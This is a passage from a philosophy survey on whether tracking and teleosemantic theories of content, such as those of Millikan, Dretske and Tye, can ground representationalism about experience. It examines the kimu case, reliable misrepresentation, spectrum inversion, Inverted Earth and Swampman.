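Schulte (2012), in *How Frogs See the World*, proposes to settle the matter empirically instead of by intuition. Neander and Schulte both argue that Millikan's answer fits badly with mainstream theories of vision, which hold that a visual system first represents an object's surface features and only then any deeper properties that matter to the animal's survival. Millikan's theory seems to imply that the frog represents food without ever representing anything as small and dark. She could reply that the earlier stages of the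 frog's visual system have consumers in the later stages, but she would then have to show that these consumers need information about size or darkness in particular.

### Whether food could be what red looks like

Millikan's theory concerns content in general, and her view of experience offers representationalists little support. Piccinini and Maley (2014), in *From phenomenology to the self-measurement methodology of first-person data*, summarise her argument that people have no method, not even a fallible one, for accurately describing their experiences from the first-person point of view. People cannot check that their ideas about experience are about anything at all. The properties they take their experiences to have may be like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Millikan does not deny that people are conscious. But representationalists appeal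 to how experience seems when one attends to it, and she doubts that attending to experience can support their claims.

Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, lists Millikan's relation as one version of tracking, alongside covariation under optimal conditions and the function of indicating. He notes that many philosophers extend tracking from beliefs to experiences. A representationalist who chose Millikan's relation would hold that what an experience is like depends on the condition that its consumers needed.

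A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski shows what this could mean for colour. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that B represents the absence of snorf. Yet if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu would run towards it, and a kimu that met a snorf might not recognise it.

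Millikan accepts this result. She distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it, and points out that without this distinction a tortoise could not represent food, since nobody can see nutritiousness. Carolyn Price also defends the result, arguing that a wish to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than a wish to see red. These replies may be adequate as an account of what the kimu seek, but they are much less convincing as an account of what the kimu enjoy. If B's content determines what being in B is like, the flowers do not look red to the kimu, and the kimu enjoy the appearance of safety each morning.

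The same problem arises for S, the state someone is in when a tomato looks red to her. Her ancestors benefited from S because red fruit was ripe. If S had no other use, it would represent ripe fruit rather than red, and she would misperceive every fire engine she saw in broad daylight.

States caused by different colours could also have the same content. Suppose an animal eats red berries and yellow grubs. Red things put it into state S, yellow things put it into state Y, and either state makes it eat whatever is in front of it. In both cases, eating worked in the past because food was there. S and Y therefore both represent food, and a representationalist who relied on Millikan's relation would have to say that red and yellow look the same to the animal, although its visual system distinguishes them.

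A defender could reply that human colour states have many consumers. People's ancestors may have used S to pick fruit, to notice a bleeding wound and to find the same flowering bush again. Ripeness was present on only some of those occasions, but a red surface was present on all of them, so perhaps S represents red after all. This is the best available reply and may give the right content for human colour vision, but it makes the look of a colour depend on how many uses the colour state has had. If later generations of kimu also used B to find red berries, B could come to represent red. The flowers would then look different to them than to their ancestors, even if their eyes and visual brain areas had not changed.

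Pautz criticises attempts to explain content by any tracking relation. He cites the disjunction, distance and determinacy problems, agrees with Lycan that the existing proposals have been a "dismal failure", and says that the programme has stagnated. He thinks that sensory experience represents observable properties in its own right, that this cannot be reduced to physical facts, and that all other determinate content depends on it. This order of explanation is the reverse of what a representationalist would take from Millikan.

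This seems too harsh a judgement on Millikan's theory of content. Her theory answers the disjunction and distance problems well, but the determinacy problem only partly. The criticism is stronger against those who extend the theory to experience, because the clearer it is that the frog's state represents food, the less its content resembles anything that vision seems to present.

Pain suits Millikan's theory better than colour does. Cutter and Tye wanted pain to represent a bodily disturbance as bad, and Pautz objected that the disturbance's badness does not cause the pain. Millikan doesn't require a state's content to be among its causes. The mechanisms that make an animal pull back or protect a limb helped its ancestors when something was harming them, so the state that activates these mechanisms could represent harm even if the nerves respond only to the lesion. Pain from a harmless lesion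 would then be a false alarm. Millikan also allows a signal to describe a condition and direct a response at the same time, so her view is compatible with part of Klein's claim that pains are commands.

But a representationalist who used Millikan's relation for the painfulness of pain and another relation for the look of red would have two rules for assigning contents to experiences. Tracking representationalism was attractive largely because it promised a single general rule. With two rules, its defenders would need a principled way to decide which one applied to the taste of a poisonous fruit.

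## Errors shared by a whole population

Each error considered so far involved a state that is right on other occasions. S is wrong about the white wall under the red lamp, but it is right about tomatoes in daylight. A state could also be wrong in the same way every time it occurs, in everyone who has it. Some philosophers think colour vision is like this. In their view, ripe tomatoes look red to people with healthy eyes in good light, but no tomato is red, because nothing has any colour.

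Mendelovici calls this kind of error reliable misrepresentation and argues that tracking theories cannot properly accommodate it. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kilos too high reliably misrepresents weight. It reads 73 every morning for a woman who weighs 70 kilos, but she can still use it to tell whether she has gained weight. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) states three conditions for such errors: the representation represents a certain property, it is false whenever someone uses it to attribute that property to a thing, and these uses reliably occur in circumstances of a particular type.

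### Wrong but useful

Her argument has four steps:

1. A tracking theory singles out certain conditions and holds that a state represents whatever it tracks in them. For Tye, these are optimal conditions. For Dretske and Millikan, they are the conditions in which the state helped the creature's ancestors.
2. A state therefore cannot misrepresent anything in those conditions.
3. But a state could be wrong every time it occurs, even in those conditions.
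4. A theory of what representation is should not rule this out in advance.

The third step relies on the fact that a reliable error can be useful. If your car always looks red to you, you can find it in a car park by looking for something red, whether or not anything really is red. Or suppose that nothing is really sweet or bitter. Many things that taste sweet contain sugar, and many that taste bitter are toxic, so an animal that is wrong about both tastes will still eat the right things. Nothing has to be wrong with its senses or its surroundings, and natural selection would preserve the error along with the benefit.

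Tye's definition excludes such errors. If S represents red, then under optimal conditions S occurs only if something is red. To misrepresent reliably, S would have to occur under those same conditions when nothing is red, which is a contradiction. The scale, like the miscalibrated thermometer discussed earlier, is accurate by the same definition, because its "73" represents 70 kilos. Likewise, if a certain way of reflecting light regularly causes S in daylight, S accurately represents that way of reflecting light.

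Tye could say that colour vision has never operated under optimal conditions, since the definition does not require that such conditions ever obtain. But people use colour to find food and avoid danger in the sort of light in which human eyes evolved, and it would be strange to call those conditions less than optimal just to allow for the error.

### Whether function theories do better

Teleological theories allow for some of these errors because they derive a state's content from the past, and the surroundings may have changed since then. Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, defends a theory like Millikan's with the example of a toad that grows up in a laboratory, where every small moving thing it sees is a nutritious pellet. If the toad's state represents flies, as Artiga assumes, the toad is wrong all its life, and every toad would be wrong if flies became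 extinct.

Mendelovici objects that such errors would not last. The pellets feed the toads, so after natural selection has acted on toads that eat them, the state will represent pellets and be correct. Artiga replies that this may take centuries. But such a delay would be a peculiar way to explain errors about colour. Our ancestors' surroundings would have had to be coloured and then lose their colours. We would now be wrong about the colour of every tomato, and our descendants would be right because their states would represent ways of reflecting light. Philosophers who deny that anything is coloured don't believe that this happened.

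Illusions are a better case for function theories. A circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an identical circle surrounded by small ones. Artiga treats this as a by-product of a system that usually gets sizes right, so the state still has the function of indicating the smaller size and misrepresents this circle. Mendelovici seems right that the same state is accurate when a lone circle really is that small, so it doesn't always misrepresent. But Tye and Dretske still have to explain the illusion differently. Like the faint flashes that people seem to see in complete darkness, it affects healthy eyes in ordinary conditions, so Tye has to exclude surrounding circles from optimal conditions. Dretske can say that the state fails to perform its function.

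Mendelovici also accepts that a type of bee dance could be wrong every time. Suppose there is never nectar north of any hive, but something regularly makes bees dance as if there were. Millikan's general rule for bee dances gives these a content, and they are always false. Mendelovici considers this case too contrived to resemble colour, where the whole system of states would be wrong. She and Artiga agree that function theories exclude the kind of error that matters to her, in which a state has helped creatures for generations by tracking one property while representing another that was never there.

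### Replies on behalf of tracking

Artiga doesn't think this exclusion counts against the theory. If a state represents whatever explains why natural selection favoured it, it cannot represent anything else. He says that complaining about this only restates the theory. Mendelovici answers that even an immediate consequence of a theory can be unacceptable. She is right, but she needs independent reasons to reject this consequence, and she offers two.

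People can recognise a dictionary in a dark room by how heavy it feels, but they may infer that it would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. Mendelovici suggests that the feeling of heaviness might represent a property that the dictionary has by itself, although it tracks a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. People would then recognise the dictionary because the feeling tracks that relation reliably, and make the mistake about the Moon because the feeling's content is false. A tracking theorist could instead say that the feeling represents the relation correctly, and that the mistake lies in believing the relation would be the same on the Moon.

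Her other reason is that tracking theories make it too easy to prove that colours exist. The proof would need only two facts, that people have experiences that represent red and that these experiences occur in the conditions that fix content. It would then follow that some things are red, or at least were in the past, even if no one had studied the surfaces of objects. Artiga replies that both facts need empirical support, since introspection alone cannot reveal what a colour experience represents. He adds that scientists already argue in this way. Only about 35 of some 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous, so some scientists doubt that people evolved a special fear of spiders. They assume that such a fear would require enough poisonous spiders in the past.

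This comparison supports Mendelovici as much as Artiga. The scientists count poisonous spiders to test a claim about fear, rather than inferring from the fear that spiders are poisonous. But Artiga is right that people would have to know a lot about surfaces and eyes before they could establish what colour experiences represent.

Artiga also explains that if research found that colour experiences had never tracked anything, his theory would imply that they represent nothing and so cannot misrepresent. He can accept this because his theory is about the content of experiences, not what they are like. Representationalists cannot accept it, because they hold that an experience's phenomenal character depends on its content. On their view, an experience with no colour content could not present a tomato as looking red, yet tomatoes do look red.

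One could also limit tracking theories to the actual world and admit that creatures in other possible worlds might reliably misrepresent. Mendelovici replies that tracking would then not be enough for representation, since those creatures' states would track one thing in the right way but represent another.

The best reply for tracking theorists is to deny each alleged case in turn. Tye would say that colour experience correctly represents ways of reflecting light. Mendelovici answers that other evidence about content, including behaviour, neuroscience and introspection, might not agree with the theory. Introspection is especially awkward for representationalists, because they appeal to it themselves when they say that the red seems to belong to the tomato. But redness may seem simple without being simple, just as water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen but doesn't look like one. Mendelovici's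 argument shows that tracking theorists, Dretske as much as Tye, have to settle the question about colour against those who deny that colours exist. She does not claim to have shown that any experience reliably misrepresents.

### A defect that spreads

Tye can recognise a shared error if it began after the visual system evolved. In his example, a genetic defect crosses people's colour wiring and spreads until many of them have it. Suppose red things used to cause state S in everyone and green things caused state T, and the defect reverses this in its carriers. Their states no longer track what they were designed to track, so Tye can say that they misperceive colours even if they come to outnumber everyone else. He could not say this if optimal conditions were merely the usual ones.

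The example is a form of spectrum inversion. In *Spectrum Inversion*, Ross describes two people who look at a strawberry in the same light. To one it looks the way strawberries normally look, and to the other the way limes normally look. The difference extends across a wide range of colours but never shows in their behaviour. For example, both admire the green of a glass of absinthe.

Representationalists who accept that such a case is possible must say the two experiences have different contents. The strawberry can hardly be both red and green, so one person must be wrong. Tye appeals to the design of the visual system to decide which.

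Jason Ford objects that natural selection cannot provide this reason. It favours one trait over another only if they differ in their effects on survival or reproduction, and two wirings that lead to exactly the same behaviour have the same effects. Ford illustrates this with a story about two groups, Alpha and Beta, whose colour vision differs in this way although they behave the same. To put numbers on the story, suppose each group has 1,000 members, everyone finds 10 ripe fruits a day, and each couple raises two children. After 100 generations, both groups are still the same size. If a landslide then kills 900 members of Beta, Alpha's wiring becomes ten times as common as Beta's, but only because Alpha lived on safer ground.

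One reply is that the two wirings might lead to different behaviour. Ross notes that the range of colours people can see is irregular in shape, and that some philosophers infer from this that a person with inverted colour vision would behave differently. If, say, people can distinguish more shades on the red side than on the green side, swapping the two would change which differences they noticed among ripe fruits, and selection could then favour one wiring. This may well be true of human beings, but Tye's theory is also supposed to cover creatures with perfectly symmetrical colour vision, and the reply does not apply to them.

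A better reply is that a trait can have a function without being better than every alternative. A mirror-image heart would pump just as well, but hearts are still for pumping, because animals survived by means of the hearts they had. Likewise, if the first animals with the original wiring did better than colour-blind rivals because S led them to red fruit, then S acquired the function of indicating red, even though the crossed wiring would have worked equally well. This answers Ford's objection to Tye's original example, as long as all the carriers' distant ancestors had the same wiring.

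If both wirings were equally old, S would have the function of indicating red in Alpha, and T would have it in Beta, so both groups would see colours correctly. Since Alpha's S and Beta's T would have the same content, a representationalist would also have to say that tomatoes look the same to both groups. Their experiences would then not be inverted, no matter how closely a brain in state S in one group resembled a brain in state S in the other.

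The same reasoning eventually applies to the carriers of Tye's defect. Their crossed wiring also helps them find fruit, so any child born without colour vision is at a disadvantage. Natural selection therefore preserves the crossed wiring because of what it does now. If only the last 500 generations determine a state's function and the defect is 1,000 generations old, T now has the function of indicating red in the carriers. At some point they stopped misperceiving tomatoes, which began to look red to them again, though nothing in their brains changed.

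Tye could count all of evolutionary history, which would make the error last longer. But then he would have to explain why a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. His verdict is therefore plausible soon after the defect appears but becomes less plausible over time. Mendelovici found the same instability in the toad case.

### Two states for one colour

Speaks (2009), in *An argument for the impossibility of spectrum inversion without difference in representation*, raises a question related to the one about Alpha and Beta, but about a single person. He imagines a man staring at an evenly lit wall. What the man's experience is like changes from bright red to bright green to bright blue and back, but the wall seems yellow to him throughout. Like representationalists, Speaks thinks this is impossible. If it is, the relation that gives colour states their contents cannot assign the same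 colour to two of a person's states that underlie different colour experiences.

Most tracking relations allow two different states to track the same property. On Speaks's weak notion of indication, a state indicates red if, under optimal conditions, the creature would be in that state only because of something red. Suppose that in some creature red surfaces randomly cause either state S or state T, and nothing else causes either. Both states then indicate red. Dretske's notion of function also allows this, because two parts of a body can have the same function, as the two kidneys do. If S and T underlie different experiences, the creature's experience of a red wall could keep changing while the content of that experience stayed the same.

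A representationalist can deny that S and T underlie different experiences in this creature. On her view, if two states have the same content and both meet the other conditions for experience, they have the same phenomenal character, however much they differ physically. This reply is consistent, but it can be hard to believe. If the creature learned to press one lever in S and another in T, the representationalist would have to say that the wall always looks exactly the same to it, even though it presses the correct lever each time.

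Synaesthesia, in which a stimulus to one sense automatically produces sensations that belong to another, may be a real example. Landers, in *Can Tracking Representationalism Make Sense of Synesthesia?*, argues that if content depends on causal covariation, people with synaesthesia and people without it represent the same content in different ways. Suppose a trumpet note makes a woman see a shade she never sees otherwise. Her visual state then covaries with the note, just as her hearing does, but seeing the shade isn't like hearing the note. Tye and Dretske can't easily explain this difference by different manners of representing, because they hold that all experiences represent in the same manner.

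Tye's full definition also requires a state that represents red to occur whenever something red is present. Neither S nor T does, so the definition leaves both without any colour content. Speaks illustrates how odd this is with someone whose states for yellow and orange covary properly with those colours, but whose state for red does not covary with any colour. If a screen changes from yellow to orange to red, it will seem yellow to her, then orange, and then seem to have no colour at all.

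If we keep the weaker notion of indication but add a rule that no two colour states of one creature may represent the same colour, the creature's experience of red surfaces again has no colour content. S and T are equally good candidates to represent red, so if they can't both represent it, neither does. The rule also requires a way to count states. If every physical difference makes a new state, a few extra nerve impulses would require a new colour. If we count only differences in what an experience is like, the rule relies on the phenomenal character that content was supposed to explain.

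A more flexible approach assigns contents to all of a creature's colour states at once. We consider every way of assigning a different colour to each state and choose the assignment that makes the most occurrences of those states correct. The table shows the results for two creatures that each see 100 red and 100 green surfaces in good light.

| Creature | Red surfaces cause | Green surfaces cause | Best assignment | Correct occurrences |
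|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | S 100 times | S 40 times, T 60 times | S red, T green | 160 of 200 |
| Second | S 50 times, T 50 times | U 100 times | S red, U green | 150 of 200 |
| | | | or T red, U green | 150 of 200 |

For the first creature, the new method gives both states plausible contents and counts S as an error in the 40 cases where a green surface causes it. Tye's definition would give neither state a content, because S sometimes occurs without red and T is sometimes absent when green is present.

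For the second creature, the method results in a tie. If red surfaces had caused S 51 times and T 49 times, the method would assign red to S, but T would then have to represent some other colour, such as blue, although nothing blue had ever caused it.

Resemblances among the states might break the tie. If T is more like the state that orange surfaces cause, perhaps it represents an orangey red. This is reasonable, but T has never tracked orangey-red surfaces, so its content would come partly from its resemblance to other states. Resemblance also couldn't fix all the contents by itself. Ross points out that an account of the similarities among colour experiences may leave out the individual qualities themselves. In a perfectly symmetrical range of colours, exchanging red and green would preserve every similarity, so the theory would still need tracking to determine which one a state represents.

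## Inverted Earth and Swampman

According to some theories, the content of a state depends on its present causes, and according to others, on its past causes. Both kinds of theory usually give the same result, because most people live among the same colours as their ancestors did. They give different results in two well-known thought experiments. In Inverted Earth, a traveller keeps her history but moves to new surroundings, and in Swampman, a man has surroundings but no history.

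### A traveller who notices nothing

Inverted Earth is a planet like ours, except that everything on it has the complementary colour. Ripe tomatoes are green, grass is red and the sky is yellow. The inhabitants also use colour words the other way round, so they call their green tomatoes "red". Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, imagines that scientists knock someone out and put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes. They change the pigments of her body so that it will still look normal to her, and leave her on this planet in place of her counterpart. The lenses cancel the inversion, so a green tomato puts her into S, the state in which things look red, and she notices no difference when she wakes up.

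On her first morning she misperceives every colour. If she stays for forty years, green surfaces will have caused S far more often than red ones did, and if content depends on present causes, S will then represent green.

| When and where | What she looks at | Its colour | Her state | Content, if it follows present causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth | a ripe tomato | red | S | red |
| On Earth | a lime | green | T | green |
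| Inverted Earth, first day | a ripe tomato | green | S | red (wrong) |
| Inverted Earth, after forty years | a ripe tomato | green | S | green (correct) |

Block argues that tomatoes still look to her as they always did, since she could not easily miss a reversal of all her colours. If he is right, the content of her experience has changed but its phenomenal character has not, so the two cannot be identical. Macpherson (2005), in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*, compares the experiences of the last tomato and the lime, which both represent green but differ in phenomenal character. Content would then not even determine phenomenal character, though every representationalist claims at least that it does.

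Bartlett points out in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that Gilbert Harman, a representationalist, invented the planet in 1982 to illustrate his own view. This counts against the suspicion that Block built his conclusion into the story. Harman thought that someone who had adapted to the lenses could share a brain state with a person on Earth and still see a different colour. Bartlett infers that anyone who ties experience to present causes must give a positive reason to believe that tomatoes come to look green to the traveller, not just cast doubt on Block's reasons for denying it.

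Function theories avoid the problem. On Dretske's view, S has the function of indicating red because of what it did for the traveller's ancestors, and her journey doesn't alter their lives. S still represents red after forty years, tomatoes still look red to her, and she is wrong about all of them. (If her descendants wore such lenses for thousands of generations, the function might change, as it might with an inherited colour inversion.)

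### A duplicate with no past

Donald Davidson published the Swampman story in 1987. In it, lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical duplicate of him from nearby matter. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers.

Swampman has no ancestors, so natural selection never favoured any of his states for anything. On an etiological account, neither his eyes nor his state S has a function, so S represents nothing when he looks at a tomato. If experience requires content, the tomato doesn't look any way to him, and he feels no pain when he touches a hot stove, even though he shouts and pulls back his hand.

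Macpherson reports a further worry from Sydney Shoemaker. If conscious people could have unconscious duplicates who believe they are conscious, just as we do, it seems that nobody could know she isn't one of them. Macpherson is not persuaded, and a function theorist has a partial answer. Beliefs need functions too, so Swampman has no beliefs when he leaves the swamp and isn't mistaken about being conscious. But Dretske allows that learning can give states functions, so after some years Swampman could presumably have beliefs but still no experiences. He might then falsely believe that tomatoes look red to him.

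Together the stories form a dilemma. If present causes fix content, Swampman can see red, but the traveller's experiences must change without her noticing. If a history of selection fixes content, the traveller's experiences stay as they were, but Swampman has no experiences.

### Tye's successive answers

In 1995, Tye tried to give the natural verdict on both stories by holding a mixed view (Speaks 2009, *Inverted earth*). For a creature that evolved, content depended on the conditions for which natural selection had designed its senses. For a creature without a design, it depended on normal conditions in its present surroundings. The traveller's S therefore still represented red, and Swampman's S did too, because red surfaces would regularly cause it on Earth.

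Block replied in 1998 that scientists could also put lenses in Swampman's eyes and take him to Inverted Earth. Since Swampman has no design, only his surroundings determine what his states represent, and after forty years S represents green in him. Yet he would notice no more of a change than the original traveller did.

In the same year, Tye (1998), in *Inverted earth, swampman, and representationalism*, defined normal conditions for a creature without a design as those of the environment in which it is located or settled, provided that it functions well there for long enough. If light bent so that Swampman badly misjudged shapes and sizes, he wouldn't last long, so those conditions wouldn't count as normal. This allows Swampman to misperceive things, but it doesn't answer Block, because a Swampman who has spent forty years on Inverted Earth is settled there and functions well.

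One option was to accept that tomatoes come to look green to Swampman, and to explain why he doesn't notice. Tye suggested that memories also take their content from present surroundings. Swampman's memory of the tomatoes on Earth would then come to present them as green, matching what he sees. Tye added that recalling a scene is more like making a sketch than taking out a photograph, and that present concepts can distort the sketch. Bartlett answers that this explains only how a change could escape notice, and gives no reason to think that there is a change. The point about sketches is weaker still, since it concerns how human memory happens to work, and a traveller with a photographic memory might notice the change.

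Macpherson tests the appeal to memory with the case of a frequent flyer who wears the lenses only on Inverted Earth, and who puts them in and takes them out in a grey room. Throughout the trip, she pictures how tomatoes looked at her last stop. If the content of her experience depends on which planet she is on, she will notice nothing only if the colour in her mental image switches while she is attending to it. Tye himself denies that a person could miss such a change within a single setting.

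### What a tomato would look like halfway

The change in content would also have to happen in some particular way over time. Suppose, for example, that content depends on what caused S over the previous twenty years. After five years on Inverted Earth, green surfaces have caused S for a quarter of that period, and after ten years for half of it. How does a tomato look to the traveller then?

Her experience might pass from red through orange and yellow to green. But nothing orange or yellow has been causing S, so her experience would take on those colours without tracking them, which Speaks notes a representationalist cannot allow. Another possibility is that the tomato looks "red or green" for a while, but Macpherson finds no plausible phenomenal character to match that content, and Tye's own treatment of disjunctions excludes it anyway.

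Gray (2003), in *Tye's Representationalism*, describes a conclusion Tye drew from that treatment. Tye imagined a simple creature whose receptors would respond to several kinds of energy, but which encounters only one in its environment. Its sensory state represents that kind of energy, and it has experiences. A physical duplicate on another planet encounters several kinds, each of which causes the same state. Tye concluded that the duplicate's state represents nothing and that the duplicate has no experiences. Gray objects that people feel the same warmth whether heat reaches the skin by contact, as in a bath, or by radiation, as from the sun, though these are very different physical processes.

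If Tye was right about the simple creature, tomatoes would look colourless to the traveller for some years in the middle and then look coloured again. She would almost certainly notice this and mention it. A sudden switch from red one day to green the next would be at least as noticeable.

Lycan is less worried and thinks that a very slow change might go unnoticed. Bartlett replies with the case of Kay, who can detect the slightest drift in colour because surgeons have improved her eyesight. If Kay remarks that tomatoes look different, something in her body must have changed to make her say so, and that physical change would explain why the tomatoes look different without any appeal to the planet she is on. Lycan would need a change that no possible observer could notice. Tye could not describe the transition, so he gave up the view that her experience changes.

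### Excluding the lenses

In 2000 Tye settled on a different answer. His definition concerns what would cause S under optimal conditions, and he held that conditions are not optimal for a normal human being wearing inverting lenses. Without the lenses, red surfaces would cause S in the traveller, so S represents red in her however long she stays. The same goes for a Swampman whose lenses the scientists inserted on the way. What S represents doesn't change in either of them, so Tye has no transition to describe and no failure of memory to explain.

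The table gives the content of S in each case on the theories considered so far.

| What fixes content | Traveller after forty years | Swampman on Earth | Swampman after forty years on Inverted Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present causes | green | red | green |
| Tye in 1995 and 1998 | red | red | green |
| Tye in 2000 | red | red | red |
| Functions from natural selection (Dretske, Neander) | red | nothing | nothing |
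| The needs of consumers (Millikan) | as on Earth, unless she learns new uses for S | nothing at first | nothing, unless he learns to use S |

For a representationalist who adopted one of these theories, the entries would also settle how the tomato looks.

Tye's revised answer is the only one in the table on which everyone sees red. Speaks asks whether it also covers a duplicate that forms on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in place. Suppose lightning there produces a copy of the traveller as she was on the day she arrived. The two stand side by side and look at the same green tomato, and both are in S.

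Tye can say that the lenses interfere with the traveller's eyes, which used to work without them, but the duplicate's eyes have never worked without them. He also can't say that human eyes are meant to have no such lenses, because the duplicate has no human ancestors. By the test of functioning well, she even does better with the lenses. Like the traveller, she is disposed to eat a tomato when it puts her into S. With the lenses in, ripe tomatoes put her into S and she picks them. If someone took the lenses out, ripe tomatoes would put her into T and she would leave them on the vine.

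So it seems that the duplicate's lenses should count as part of her, much like the natural lenses in anyone's eyes, and S then represents green in her. The tomato looks green to the duplicate and red to the traveller, although their bodies are exactly alike and they face the same thing. Tye could consistently accept this, since he had already accepted that the simple creature and its duplicate differ in whether they have experiences at all. But the only relevant difference between the two women is in their pasts, so accepting it would make experience depend on history after all, which is what people found hard to believe in Dretske's account of Swampman.

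Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, raises a different objection to the appeal to functioning well. He describes a creature with a new inner state that makes it avoid a certain slithering animal. The animal is harmless, so the state does the creature no good and wastes its energy. On Tye's 1998 account, the state presumably represents nothing, so the creature has no experience of the animal. Then the animals catch a disease that would kill the creature if it touched one. Avoiding them is now useful, so on this account the state acquires a content and the creature becomes conscious of them, though neither its body nor its behavior has changed.

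According to Peters, Tye later agreed with Dretske that Swampman has no conscious states. Tye's more recent panpsychism may reopen the question. Swampman's brain would contain the ingredient Tye calls consciousness* and have a global workspace like anyone else's, but we would still need to know what its states represented.

### How the traveller describes the tomato

Macpherson raises a problem for everyone who holds that the traveller's experience stays the same, including Dretske. After forty years, the traveller speaks the local language. When she says "That tomato is red", many philosophers would take her to mean that the tomato is green, because "red" means green there and she applies it to green tomatoes. Dretske and Tye accept that her beliefs change in this way.

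But she also says "That tomato looks red to me". If "red" means green, she is saying that the tomato looks green, which is false on their view. She is then wrong about how every coloured thing looks to her, and she could not correct the mistake by paying attention.

One could reply that she means only that the tomato gives her the kind of experience that green things typically give her, which is true. Macpherson answers by imagining a woman in a room where everything keeps changing colour, while a succession of lenses keeps things looking as they normally do. The woman stays in touch with the outside world by radio. When she says that a tomato looks red to her, she seems to be right, even though after long enough in the room no single colour typically causes that kind of experience in her.

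A representationalist could instead hold that thoughts about colour get their content from colour experiences. The traveller would still think that tomatoes are red, so her beliefs about their colour would be false, but her beliefs about her own experience would be true. Macpherson considers this a radical break with the familiar arguments that the content of thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. I think Speaks is right to disagree. Those arguments were meant to show that some contents depend on things outside the head, and that is compatible with the content of colour beliefs depending on those things only through experience.

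### Accepting the result

Dretske responds to the Swampman case by accepting that Swampman has no experiences. Suppose, by analogy, that lightning assembles a car out of scrap, with a needle on the dashboard that never moves. In an ordinary car we would say that the fuel gauge was broken, but here it isn't clear that the needle is a fuel gauge or that anything is wrong with it, since nobody put it there to show the petrol level.

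This makes it plausible that Swampman's states have no functions, and the same might be true of a neural network whose connections came about by chance. It gives less support to the claim that Swampman feels no pain when he touches the stove. Pain does not seem to depend on function in the way that a needle's being broken seems to. Macpherson says most philosophers would regard Dretske's conclusion as a refutation of the view that leads to it.

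### Whether imaginary creatures matter

Millikan, Neander and Papineau deny that the story bears on their theories, which are meant to explain what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), Papineau even says that Swampman is "not even the start of an objection". He compares the case to Hilary Putnam's imagined planet where the clear liquid in the lakes is another compound, XYZ. Imagining such a planet doesn't refute the finding that water is H2O, because the liquid would only look like water. Swampman, likewise, would only look like a creature that represents things.

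Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the two cases differ. Being H2O explains why water boils, flows and dissolves things as it does. A history of selection doesn't explain in the same way how a brain state behaves now, since Swampman's states behave identically without one. Going together in the actual world is also not enough. For example, covering 71 per cent of the Earth is not what makes water water, even though water is the liquid that does so.

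Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, grants much of this, including that functions that have nothing to do with history can usefully explain behaviour. But he thinks Schulte has asked for the wrong explanation. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, an ability to swoop and large mouths or beaks. Their bodies explain how each of them catches insects. To explain why these features occur together in such different animals, one has to mention that natural selection shaped all of them for the same task.

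Papineau argues that representation is such a kind. Animals in separate lineages have inner states that stand in for distant conditions and guide suitable behaviour. These states also tend to come in ranges, occur reliably under varied stimulation, depend on earlier representations and improve with learning. These features go together because similar pressures repeatedly produced them, so Papineau identifies the nature of representation with that history.

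This is a good answer to Schulte, though it may not help a representationalist much. The comparison with water relies on a difference between how a thing appears and what it is, and Saul Kripke argued that there is no such difference for pain. A liquid can seem like water without being water, but if something feels to Swampman exactly as pain feels to us, he is in pain. A defender has to insist, as Dretske does, that nothing feels any way to Swampman. One might also doubt that a theory of a scientific kind can ignore imaginary cases. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, argues against Millikan that even an outlandish story can teach us about such a kind, if we treat it as an illustration of how scientists reason and not as a specimen of the kind.

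### The first creature with a new state

Papineau conceded in 2001 that actual Swampmen would be a real threat to his theory. Peters argues that many real creatures have been in much the same position. At some point, a mutation gave an animal a new inner state, R, which covaried with some condition in its surroundings and led to useful behaviour, so the animal lived longer and passed R on to its offspring. On Papineau's theory, R can represent the condition in the offspring, where it has a short history of selection, but represents nothing in the parent, where it has none, even though parent and offspring behave in exactly the same way. The problem remains even if evolution is gradual, because some state must still have been the first to represent anything. Peters thinks that every later type of representation must also have had a first owner.

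Function theorists can reduce the number of these cases. A new state often arises within an old system, such as a visual system that already registers many colours. A general rule can then give the new state a content immediately, as with a bee dance of a new length. This does not cover the earliest sensory states, which had no older system to arise within.

Even if the first animals with a new sensory state represented nothing because the state had not yet acquired a function, this may do little harm to a theory of experience. Representationalists hold that a state must also be available to beliefs or something like them to be an experience. The earliest animals with sensory states presumably had no beliefs, so neither they nor their offspring had experiences. By the time some animal could form beliefs, its sensory states had long had their functions. If availability depends only on how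 the brain works, as Tye held, the first animal with experiences had them as fully as its offspring did. The problem is more serious for Dretske, who requires that a state have the function of supplying information to conceptual systems. On his view, the first animal whose states supplied this information would have had no experiences, but its offspring, with the same abilities, might have had them.

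In 1989, Graham Macdonald raised a related puzzle about how representation could have begun. If the first animal's state represents nothing, natural selection cannot favour it for representing something. Dretske can answer that the state already indicated the condition, and that selection favoured it for doing so.

### Functions without a history

Other philosophers explain content by functions that don't depend on history. For Timothy Schroeder, a thing's function is to do whatever a regulating system keeps correcting it towards, as the body corrects its own temperature. For Bence Nanay, a thing's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness now. Swampman's body regulates itself and benefits from its parts as Davidson's did, so on both accounts his states have functions and therefore contents.

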